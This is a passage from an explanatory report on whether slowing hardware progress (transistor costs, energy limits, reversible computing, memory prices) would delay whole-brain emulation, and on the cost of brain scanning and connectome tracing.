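A dollar also bought no more transistors in Nvidia's leading chip in 2022 than in 2016. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, that chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The P100 had about 15 billion transistors, so buyers paid roughly $370 per billion transistors in 2016 and $425 in 2022. Those prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, so the manufacturing cost per transistor may have risen less or even fallen. The lack of improvement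 in price supports the commenter who told Hanson that cheaper transistors mattered more than stacked ones.

### Computation per dollar

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 GPU does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its older P100, because designers got more arithmetic out of each transistor. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have included tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers very quickly. AI developers have also learned to use numbers with fewer digits, which need less circuitry.

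Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit computing power per chip doubled every 1.43 years, and 32-bit power doubled every 1.67 years. Chip prices also doubled about every five years, so computing power per dollar grew more slowly. 16-bit power per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling about every 2 years, and 32-bit power per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

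Recent data show no slowdown in AI chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's longer-run figure is a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

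These figures overstate the gains for an emulation, because from 2020 on the 32-bit trend includes tensor cores, which an emulation could hardly use. The H100 can do 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and the P100 about 10 trillion, so the H100 is six or seven times as fast at six times the price. The ordinary computation an emulation needs therefore hardly improved per dollar in the six years between the two chips.

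The slowdown in 64-bit performance is partly a choice by manufacturers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's 64-bit performance has fallen since the H100, while a 2025 chip from its rival AMD offers about 63 times as much as Nvidia's best chip of that year. If emulation became a large market, manufacturers could give more of each chip to ordinary arithmetic. AI may lose one source of improvement, because its number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

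Much of the growth in the world's computing power came from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose almost 16-fold, and each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance. Quarterly sales of computing power therefore grew about 40-fold, and spending accounted for roughly three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. An emulation project with a fixed budget would have gained only 2.5 times as much performance.

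### Did the switch to parallel software slow the gains?

*The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2023) describes research on the switch to multi-processor chips in the mid-2000s. Many companies had software that was poorly suited to the new chips, and they benefited much less from later improvements. A commenter on Hanson's post had asked for this kind of evidence and not found it.

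GPUs and AI made parallel computing routine for work that divides easily. The five fastest supercomputers in June 2025 all used GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of the best Nvidia chip grew about 69% a year, only a little slower than desktop processors improved in the late 1990s.

The end of rising clock speeds may even have helped emulation. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that earlier unconventional computers, including the highly parallel Connection Machine, failed because ordinary processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook the new designs. Once ordinary processors stopped getting much faster, parallel machines no longer faced that competition. An emulation project today could use chips, networks and programming tools that AI companies have already paid for. Hanson's reasoning about this part of his sequence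 has held up well.

### Stacking runs into heat

In 2013 Hanson expected 3D chips to bring another slowdown within about a decade. So far manufacturers have mostly stacked memory chips, and Nvidia has used stacked memory in its data-centre GPUs since 2016. To make larger processors, manufacturers have mainly placed pieces of silicon side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, join separate pieces because a single piece was already close to the largest area that the manufacturing equipment can print. Chips with many layers of logic are still mostly at the planning stage.

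Heat is a serious obstacle to stacking chips in layers. Each added layer produces more heat, which has to leave through the same surface. Using the industry roadmap, Frank and Edwards calculated that a chip of fixed area could do at most about 14.6 times as much computation by 2037, while its energy efficiency would only double. A GPU that draws 700 watts today would draw about 5,600. If designers instead held the power constant, they would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz processor to 0.44 gigahertz, and the chip would do only about twice as much computation as now.

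Hanson treated 3D chips and reversible computing as separate stages, with software as the main difficulty of the 3D stage. But according to Frank and Edwards's figures, energy use becomes a problem when the extra layers are added. An emulation would avoid the software work because its structure is parallel, but the chip would still produce as much heat.

### Energy and the Landauer limit

Energy efficiency doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that, according to trends that Ho and colleagues cite. AI chips have improved somewhat faster than the post-2000 trend, doubling in efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

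Physics sets a floor for conventional chips. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. When a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, nobody can tell from the result whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. The lost information ends up in the chip's surroundings as heat.

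How far chips are above the limit depends on what one measures:

| Use of energy | Joules | Multiple of the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a minimal gate, 2022 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,700 |
| Typical logic signal, projected for about 2030 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
| One 16-bit tensor operation on an H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
| One ordinary 32-bit operation on an H100 | 10⁻¹¹ | 3.6 billion |

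The two gate figures come from Frank and Edwards, and the others are the H100's power divided by its peak speed. A whole operation erases many bits, so its energy use could never fall to the limit for erasing one bit. It also involves moving data, which takes a lot of energy. Ho and colleagues put the arithmetic for a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), but reading a single bit from DRAM at about 5. An emulation does little arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so better arithmetic circuits alone would save it less energy than they save most programs.

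### When conventional chips stop improving

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that chips would reach the Landauer limit in 15 to 60 years if efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. At the slower pace since 2000, it would take about 26 to 103 years, so chips would reach the limit between about 2042 and 2119.

Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before that. At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons move randomly, and a signal has to be much stronger than this thermal noise or the chip will make errors. Frank and Edwards read the roadmap as showing that the energy of a typical signal will halve once more, then stop falling around 2030. It could perhaps fall by another factor of four before thermal noise became a problem, for a total factor of about eight.

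Ho and colleagues are far more optimistic. They estimated the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires in a highly optimised chip, then ran a simulation over the plausible range of each quantity. Their central estimate is that energy efficiency can still improve about 207-fold over the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency doubled every 2 to 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate between about 2037 and 2043.

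These estimates differ partly because Frank and Edwards's factor of eight applies to the basic circuits, while Ho and colleagues also allow for designs that switch fewer transistors per operation. Frank and Edwards found that better circuits and better use of them by designers each contributed about a 200-fold gain in efficiency between a leading supercomputer of 1997 and one of 2022.

Hanson's later date for the slowdown from reversible computing, about 2030, may prove right for a different reason. He tied the slowdown to chips reaching the Landauer limit, which he expected around 2035, but in the roadmap, chips stop improving around 2030, still at tens of thousands of times that limit.

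The gap between the estimates matters for an emulation that has to compete with human workers. At peak speed, the 4,600 H100s that could do the arithmetic for the event-driven scenario would draw about 3.2 megawatts, which costs about $320 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling efficiency would cut that to $160, an eightfold gain to $40, and a 207-fold gain to less than $2. If Ho and colleagues are right, conventional chips could make this emulation's arithmetic cheap enough. If efficiency can improve only eightfold, electricity alone would cost more than many workers earn, unless simpler neuron models were good enough or engineers found another way to save energy.

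### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing is the main candidate. Landauer had considered a machine that never erased anything, but its memory would soon fill with old results. His colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973, which Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) and Works in Progress both describe:

1. The computer runs the calculation forward and keeps every intermediate result.
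2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the calculation backward, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its original blank state.

A reversible computer can save the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which leaves only the input and the answer without erasing anything. This method takes about twice as long as an ordinary calculation and needs room for all the intermediate results. In 1989 Bennett published a version that clears them in stages. Hanson says in *Slowing Computer Gains* that this version takes no extra time if spare processors do the clearing in the background, and that the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

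An emulation could use Bennett's method within each time step to clear every neuron's intermediate results. It could not easily clear the brain's previous state this way, because many different past voltages in a leaky neuron lead to almost the same present one, so the program can't run backward from the new state to the old. It would have to erase the old state. In the event-driven scenario, each of 86 billion neurons has 20 changing values of 32 bits, which the program replaces 10,000 times a second. Erasing these 5.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second at the Landauer limit would take less than two thousandths of a watt, and synapses would add only a few per cent. Hanson's worry about agents that run indefinitely therefore looks minor for the emulation's internal workings, even if real chips erased bits at thousands of times the minimum energy.

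### Slower switching and the square-root law

Avoiding erasure saves little if the chip wastes energy whenever it switches. An ordinary gate connects a wire suddenly to the full supply voltage, and current rushes in and loses energy as heat. An adiabatic gate raises the voltage gradually, so the current stays small, and a circuit called a resonator recovers most of the energy afterwards. If the wire has capacitance C, the path has resistance R and the change takes time t, the energy lost is about

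E = CV² × RC/t,

where V is the voltage. Taking twice as long halves the loss. In other words, the energy per operation is proportional to speed. This works only up to a point, because transistors leak current the whole time, and at very low speeds the leak wastes more than slow switching saves.

Suppose a chip has N gates, each performing s operations a second, and each operation uses energy as, where a is a constant. The chip's power is then

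P = N × s × as = aNs².

If cooling limits the power to P, the fastest possible speed is s = √(P/aN), and the total number of operations per second is

Ns = √(PN/a).

Doubling the number of gates gives only √2 times as many operations, about 41% more, because every gate has to run more slowly. If the number of gates doubles every two years, computing power doubles only every four years.

This is one possible reading of Hanson's factor of two for emulation, which his post doesn't derive. The square-root law matches the cost result in his later proof, and better devices would weaken it in the same way, by lowering a.

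Earley derived a more general version from physics. In a large conventional computer, the rate of computation grows with the surface area through which heat escapes, while in a reversible one it grows with the square root of area times volume. Stacking ten layers on the same area would not increase the computing rate of a conventional chip already at its heat limit, but would make a reversible chip about 3.2 times as fast.

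An emulation could still run at human speed with the slower gates. After ten doublings in the number of gates, each gate would run 32 times more slowly. An H100's clock of 1.83 gigahertz would fall to about 57 megahertz, which still allows 5,700 cycles for each tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. Emulations running at many times human speed would have far fewer cycles for the same amount of brain activity.

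### Why reversible chips may come late

Running chips slowly makes sense only if chips are cheap compared with electricity, and today they are expensive. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. By Hanson's formula, total cost is lowest when spending on hardware and energy is equal. Epoch AI finds that the watts used per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, so energy's share of the cost is not growing. If energy efficiency stopped improving while computation per dollar kept doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, energy costs would equal hardware costs in about seven or eight years.

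Reversible computing can require far more silicon than conventional computing. In Frank and Edwards's simulations, adiabatic circuits at normal voltages did up to 21 times as much computation as conventional ones for the same power, but only at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. An H100 runs at about 86 watts per square centimetre, so an adiabatic machine with the same total power would need nearly 480 times as much silicon to do 21 times as much work, or over 20 times as much silicon per operation. Optimising the voltages raised the advantage above 100-fold, again at very low power. Reversible computing therefore depends on transistors becoming much cheaper, but their price has roughly levelled off.

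Reversible computing chips are at an early stage. Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded, has built a test chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip recovers part of the energy from each operation for use in the next, using a power supply on the chip itself. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 megahertz. If the factor compares energy use without and with recovery, the adder saved about 29%, close to the roughly 30% reported in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

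Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had focused on the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance. FirstPrinciples reported that the company planned a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that theoretical estimates put the gain in efficiency at up to 4,000-fold. In 2026, Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis* still described the company's chips as prototypes. The adder's 1.41-fold gain is about what conventional chips have achieved every 16 months since 2000.

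## How many years would a hardware slowdown add?

The delay from a slowdown depends on how much hardware still has to improve. In theory, the largest supercomputers can already run a moderately detailed human emulation, so slower progress would not postpone a first run at that level of detail. An emulation that competes with well-paid human workers needs hardware roughly 200 times cheaper. If computing power per dollar now doubles every two years, halving the rate of progress would postpone that milestone by about 15 years. The delay could be much longer if the price of memory is the limiting factor.

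### The formula

Let G be the gain still needed, meaning how many times more computing power or memory a dollar must buy than it buys today. If that amount doubles every T years, the wait is

W = T × log₂ G.

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. An eightfold gain takes three doublings, or six years if each takes two years. When G is 1 or less, the hardware is already good enough, so the doubling time makes no difference.

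If hardware progress slows by a factor k, each remaining doubling takes kT years instead of T, which adds (k − 1) × W years to a wait of W years. Hanson's limits in *Slowing Computer Gains* are a k of about two for emulation and four for computing in general. These would lengthen a two-year doubling time to four or eight years. They would add 50 or 150 years to a 50-year wait, and six or 18 years to a six-year wait.

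If emulation is W years away at the present rate of progress, and a slowdown starting u years from now divides that rate by k, the slowdown adds (k − 1) × (W − u) years, because it affects only the wait that remains when it starts. Suppose emulation needs 15 more years of progress at the present rate, and a slowdown halves that rate. A slowdown that starts now adds 15 years, one that starts in 2036 adds five, and one that starts after 2041 adds none.

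Timing matters most for reversible computing, the one change in chip design that, according to Hanson's argument, emulation can't avoid. If conventional chips stop getting more efficient around 2030, as the industry roadmap implies, about 11 of the 15 years would remain at that point. If they keep improving until 2050, the switch to reversible computing would come too late to affect this milestone.

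### A first run

The event-driven scenario with five-compartment neurons and learning needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of memory. El Capitan has 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes, so G is about 0.2 for computing power and almost exactly 1 for memory, and the formula gives a wait of zero years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million, which a government could afford.

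LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that ran CerebroSim in 2026, has more memory. Each of its 22,680 nodes has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of slower DDR5, according to Feng and colleagues. Together the nodes have about 13 petabytes, or 77 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, which is more than the 32 bytes per synapse the scenario needs.

These nominal figures overstate what both machines can do. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, and at that rate the emulation would take about 14 seconds to simulate one second. That is fast enough for a first run. Memory could be a bigger problem, because indexes and message buffers need space beyond the 32 bytes. CerebroSim avoided storing its synapses, but an emulation of a particular person would have to store them. El Capitan's memory is therefore too close to the requirement to rely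 on, while LineShine has some to spare.

Today's machines could run more detailed models, but only very slowly. Level 5 in the 2008 roadmap needs 10¹⁶ bytes of memory, which LineShine could hold, and 10²² FLOP/s to run in real time. Simulating one second would take about an hour at LineShine's peak speed, or nearly five days at the rate CerebroSim sustained.

Level 6, which adds chemical concentrations, needs 10¹⁸ bytes of memory, about 77 times what LineShine has. Closing that gap would take 6.3 doublings, or 13, 25 or 50 years if memory doubles every two, four or eight years. At this level, slower growth in memory would postpone even a first run, unless a sponsor paid for many times more memory than any machine has now. LineShine's processors would also need about six weeks at peak speed to simulate one second, so a simulated minute would take about seven years.

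### Running at human speed

A billion dollars buys about 38,000 H100 GPUs at $26,000 each, the 2025 price that Epoch AI uses. This is close to the 40,000 that the event-driven scenario needs for memory with 16-bit storage. If those GPUs also ran at an eighth of their peak, G would be about 1, and the only hardware improvement a billion-dollar project would still need to run at human speed would be better connections between chips.

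If the program reached only 1% of peak, as CerebroSim did, it would need about 490,000 GPUs. The gap would then be a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which would take seven, 15 or 29 years. A slowdown would matter here, but so would better software, since raising efficiency from 1% to 12.5% would close nearly the whole gap without any new hardware. A sponsor could also close the gap by spending $13 billion, which is less than AI companies spend on chips every quarter. But the extra chips would have to exchange more data, and past some point adding more would not make the emulation faster.

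### The cost of an emulated hour

Competing with human workers is a much harder target. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so an emulation running at human speed on the 20,000 GPUs assumed in the speed estimates would cost about $40,000 per hour of thought. If a senior professional costs $200 an hour, the emulation costs 200 times as much, so G is 200 and the gap is 7.6 doublings.

The table shows how the wait changes with the machine and the model. The last three columns give the years until an hour of thought costs $200, for doubling times of two, four and eight years.

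| Case | Cost per hour of thought | Doublings | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 rented GPUs, human speed | $40,000 | 7.6 | 15 | 31 | 61 |
| 40,000 rented GPUs, human speed | $80,000 | 8.6 | 17 | 35 | 69 |
| 20,000 rented GPUs, five times human speed | $8,000 | 5.3 | 11 | 21 | 43 |
| 20,000 owned GPUs, chips and electricity only | $13,000 | 6.0 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 20,000 rented GPUs, 1,000 times more costly model | $40 million | 17.6 | 35 | 70 | 141 |

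In the first row, halving the rate of progress adds 15 years, and quartering it adds 46. The second row applies if designers can't leave out half the synapses to save memory. The third assumes that a cluster of this size reaches the optimistic limit on its speed, which memory bandwidth may not allow.

An H100 bought for $26,000 and run continuously for five years costs about 59 cents an hour, plus 7 cents for electricity. The owner also has to pay for servers, networking, cooling and staff, which reduces the savings from owning the machine. The true cost therefore lies somewhere between the first row and the fourth.

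The last row shows the effect of needing a finer model. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and adds 20, 40 or 80 years. These figures assume that the total hardware cost grows a thousandfold. Finer models need far more extra processing than extra memory, so the delay would come mostly from processors.

The timeline depends as much on the wage emulations must compete with as on the hardware. If AI systems pushed the price of skilled mental work down to $20 an hour, emulations would need another 3.3 doublings to compete, which would take 7, 13 or 27 more years depending on how fast hardware improves.

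### Whether memory sets the pace

The doubling times of two, four and eight years are round numbers. Measured rates of improvement depend on which resource a buyer needs. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%.

| What must get 200 times cheaper | Doubling time in years | Wait in years | Wait if progress halves |
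|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 13 | 26 |
| 32-bit computing power, 2007–2025 | 2.5 | 19 | 38 |
| GPU memory capacity, 2007–2025 | 8.0 | 61 | 122 |
| GPU memory bandwidth, 2007–2025 | 9.2 | 70 | 141 |

Memory capacity determines how many GPUs the $40,000 estimate includes, so the third row applies if emulations keep running on GPUs. The wait is then 61 years without any slowdown, the same as if everything had been doubling every two years and then slowed by Hanson's factor of four.

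It also changes which slowdowns matter. If progress in processors halved, so that computing power per dollar doubled every five years, computing would still get cheaper faster than memory. The slowdown would barely delay the date when the emulation became affordable, whereas a slowdown in memory would delay it by decades.

The 61-year estimate is probably too pessimistic. A GPU's price covers its arithmetic circuits and Nvidia's profit as well as its memory, and GPU prices have risen steeply. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that GPUs with high-bandwidth memory offer much more memory per chip than those without it, but their higher prices cancel most of the advantage. A buyer who mainly wanted memory could choose a machine with more ordinary memory, such as LineShine, whose nodes have eight times as much DDR5 as high-bandwidth memory. If ordinary memory chips halved in price every three years,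 a 200-fold gain would take 23 years. However, the emulation would run more slowly, because the processors would wait longer for each synapse's data.

### What shortens the wait

A project that wants to run only one emulation can spend more instead of waiting for better hardware. Multiplying its budget by b removes log₂ b of the doublings it would have to wait for, so a tenfold budget removes 3.3, which saves seven years at the two-year pace and 27 at the eight-year pace. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. A project that could always afford the same share of those chips would close a thousandfold gap in about seven and a half years. However, much of that growth comes from rising spending, which can't outpace the economy forever and doesn't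 make an hour of emulated work cheaper.

Running more slowly helps a first run in the same way, but only by reducing the computing power it needs. An emulation at a hundredth of human speed needs 6.6 fewer doublings in processors but just as many in memory. Slowing down can even make each hour of thought more expensive, because memory determines the size of the $40,000 machine. At half speed, the emulation would occupy the same GPUs for twice as long, so each hour of thought would cost $80,000.

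Better algorithms reduce the gap. Switching from clock-driven to event-driven updates cut the computation in the moderately complex scenario by a factor of 44, equivalent to 5.5 doublings, or 11 years of hardware progress at the two-year pace. It didn't reduce the memory needed. Leaving out half the synapses would reduce memory by one doubling, and leaving out 90% would reduce it by 3.3, if the emulation still behaved like the original brain.

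The slower hardware improves, the more years each of these savings is worth. One doubling from software saves two years when hardware doubles every two years, and eight years when it doubles every eight. Steady progress in software would also soften a slowdown. If hardware doubles every T years and software halves an emulation's requirements every A years, the two rates add:

1/T(combined) = 1/T + 1/A.

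Suppose hardware performance doubles every two years (T = 2) and software efficiency doubles every four (A = 4). The combined doubling time is 1.33 years, so a 200-fold gap closes in about ten years. If hardware progress slows to half that rate, the combined doubling time rises to two years and the gap closes in about 15. Halving the rate of hardware progress therefore adds about five years, which makes the wait only 1.5 times as long. The value of A is invented, because nobody has measured how quickly brain-simulation software improves.

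### Sandberg's simulation

The formula treats the gap and the doubling time as known. Sandberg instead used the Monte Carlo method. He drew uncertain quantities at random, calculated an arrival date from them, and repeated this 100,000 times to get a spread of dates rather than a single one.

His 2014 model sets four conditions: enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a way to scan a whole brain, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run of the simulation went through these steps:

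1. It picked a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (about level 5) and usually within a level or so of it, and looked up the computing power needed.
2. It picked a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, giving each tenfold range the same chance.
3. It drew a random sample from historical data on computing power per dollar and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The hardware was ready when the budget could buy enough computing power.
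4. It picked a date in the next 30 years for serious research on scanning to begin. Scanning then took about ten years, give or take ten. Neuroscience started on the same date but had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
5. It took the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates as the arrival of emulation.

Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computer prices and with a pure exponential curve that never levels off.

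| Hardware curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs that never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data from Koh and Magee (2006) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, data from Nordhaus (2001) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The exponential version gives the latest dates, even though it assumes no limit to progress, because its curve follows the average trend over many decades, which was slower than the more recent trend. The S-curves climb faster before they flatten. The arrival date of emulation therefore depends more on the speed of progress over the next few decades than on whether progress eventually stops, provided it doesn't stop too soon. The 51-year difference between 2064 and 2115 is also the model's own example of how much slower hardware could delay emulation.

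The medians leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. In the first version, 80% of runs succeed and their median is 2064, so only 40% of all runs have succeeded by then. Half have succeeded by some date between 2064 and 2080. The second version is much more pessimistic, even though its median is earlier, at 2059. More than half of its runs fail, so there is no date by which half have succeeded.

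The same problem affects the figures for which ingredient came last. Hardware came last in 56% of cases in the first version and 32% in the second, which used the older data. These must be shares of the successful runs, since 51% of all runs in the second version failed for lack of hardware. Counting those failures as well, hardware was either last or never good enough in about 65% of runs in the first version and 67% in the second. So hardware was no less important with the older data, but many runs in which it would have come last failed instead.

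If hardware arrived one year later in every run, emulation would arrive a year later only in runs where hardware was the last ingredient. Given these shares, the average delay among successful runs would be about 0.56 years in the first version and 0.32 years in the second. A longer hardware delay would postpone emulation by a larger fraction of that time, because hardware would become the last ingredient in more runs.

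### How far to trust the model

Sandberg said that the predictions deserve "a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses. Nobody had good evidence in 2014 for how long the neuroscience would take, and a spread of 30 years mostly reflects that ignorance. He also doubted that anyone could estimate the time in advance, since researchers learn what kind of problem they face only by working on it.

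The hardware curves are based on data, but their long-range forecasts are very uncertain. In the first version, the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing each bit in a single atom could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. At that rate, a dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of such a computer to reach the top of the range.

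Even the median curve now looks too steep. It reaches about 8 × 10²⁶ instructions a second per dollar by 2100, while an H100 at its 2025 price provides about 2.6 × 10⁹ ordinary 32-bit operations a second per dollar. Closing that gap would take 58 doublings in 74 years, or one every 15 months. Computing power per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled about every two and a half years, even with tensor cores included. The median curve in the older data requires 18 doublings by 2100, or about one every four years. That is similar to Hanson's factor-of-two slowdown, and half the runs in that version never reach emulation.

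Sandberg's model also leaves out the cost of energy. Most of its scenarios use far more energy than a biological brain, and some use more than the world's entire electricity production. Including energy costs would delay emulation most in the runs where it arrives early, because those runs rely on inefficient hardware.

However, Sandberg's simulation may overestimate the computing power that emulation needs. Level 5 needs about 30,000 times as much as the event-driven scenario with five compartments per neuron, a difference of 15 doublings. If the event-driven scenario is good enough, the simulation's hardware dates are decades too late.

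Sandberg's model is most outdated in leaving out memory. He was right to expect enough storage for a level 5 emulation long before enough processing power, since LineShine has the memory for one today but would run it thousands of times too slowly. The event-driven scenario needs far less arithmetic but still has to store every synapse, which fits the 2025 judgement of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory is now a bigger bottleneck than processing power.

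For example, a project with about $32 million, the midpoint of Sandberg's budget range on a logarithmic scale, could buy around 1,200 H100s. The event-driven scenario needs the peak computing power of 5,000 H100s, which is two doublings more and would take about five years at the measured rate. It also needs the memory of 40,000 H100s, which is five doublings more and would take 40 years at the rate at which GPU memory per dollar has grown.

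## Are scanning and brain modelling now slower than the hardware?

Scanning and brain modelling are almost certainly now slower than the hardware for a first human emulation at a moderate level of detail. The largest supercomputers could already run one in theory, but nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. Imaging a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years. Progress in brain modelling is harder to measure, but scientists still cannot emulate a worm with 300 neurons, 40 years after they published its wiring. A hardware slowdown would therefore delay a first emulation mainly by making scanning and modelling harder.

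### Imaging a whole brain

The thinnest axons (neurons' output fibres) are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 250 nanometres, so it cannot show which neurons connect. Researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

Electron microscopes can resolve such details. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out, and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. A beam of electrons then sweeps over each slice while detectors record how the tissue scatters them. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such a machine can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but only 100 to 200 million on average once downtime and sample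 changes count. At the higher average, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take:

500 mm³ ÷ (10 nm)³ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels a second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 machine-years

Twenty microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years. A human brain of 1.2 litres is 2,400 times as large and would take one microscope about 190,000 years. Scanning it in four years would require 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $24 billion to $480 billion, before maintenance and staff.

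Even this may be optimistic. Elsewhere in their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 machine-years. At that rate, a human brain would take about 500,000 to 600,000 machine-years.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a sharper beam. Technicians link the tissue's proteins to a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue with chemicals and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly and carry the proteins with it. Repeating the process with a second gel can make the tissue about 16 times as wide, so a 20-nanometre gap becomes 320 nanometres, which a light microscope can resolve. A whole human brain would swell to almost 5,000 litres, although technicians would expand it in thin sections.

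In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex with a standard light microscope. They imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or 1.3 cubic millimetres a year if the microscope never stopped. That is slower than electron microscopy, but the microscope they used limited the speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast, but its resolution of about 250 nanometres is far too coarse for tracing every neuron.

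| Method | Mouse brain, machine-years | Human brain, machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 |

Nobody has yet built a microscope with the combination in the last row. If one cost as much as ExA-SPIM does now ($175,000 to $250,000), the 4,000 machines needed to image a human brain in four years would cost $0.7 billion to $1 billion. The total would rise if technicians had to stain and image the tissue several times to identify different molecules.

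### Tracing the neurons

A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. A mistake by the tracing software in any one of them can cut the axon in two or join it to another cell, and a human proofreader has to find and fix it.

Connectome mapping has become much cheaper. Researchers traced the first worm connectome by hand in a 15-year project that cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Costs have halved roughly every five years since 1986. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Reaching that would take another 13 halvings, or nearly 70 years at the current pace.

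That extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Automation has recently sped up, but mammalian neurons are much harder to trace than those of flies or fish. Proofreading FlyWire, a fruit fly connectome, took about 19 minutes per neuron. Proofreading just the local branches of a large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In the best-studied cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, proofreaders had finished about 2% of the neurons by early 2025. In a similar piece of human cortex, they had finished 104 of about 16,000.

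Schons cites a 2023 analysis by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that put the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion, while Zanichelli and colleagues give "upwards of $1 billion". Both figures predate PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google released in 2025. It generates many ways to join fragments, and a second neural network then checks whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. On high-quality images, this increased the amount of tissue proofread per hour 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres.

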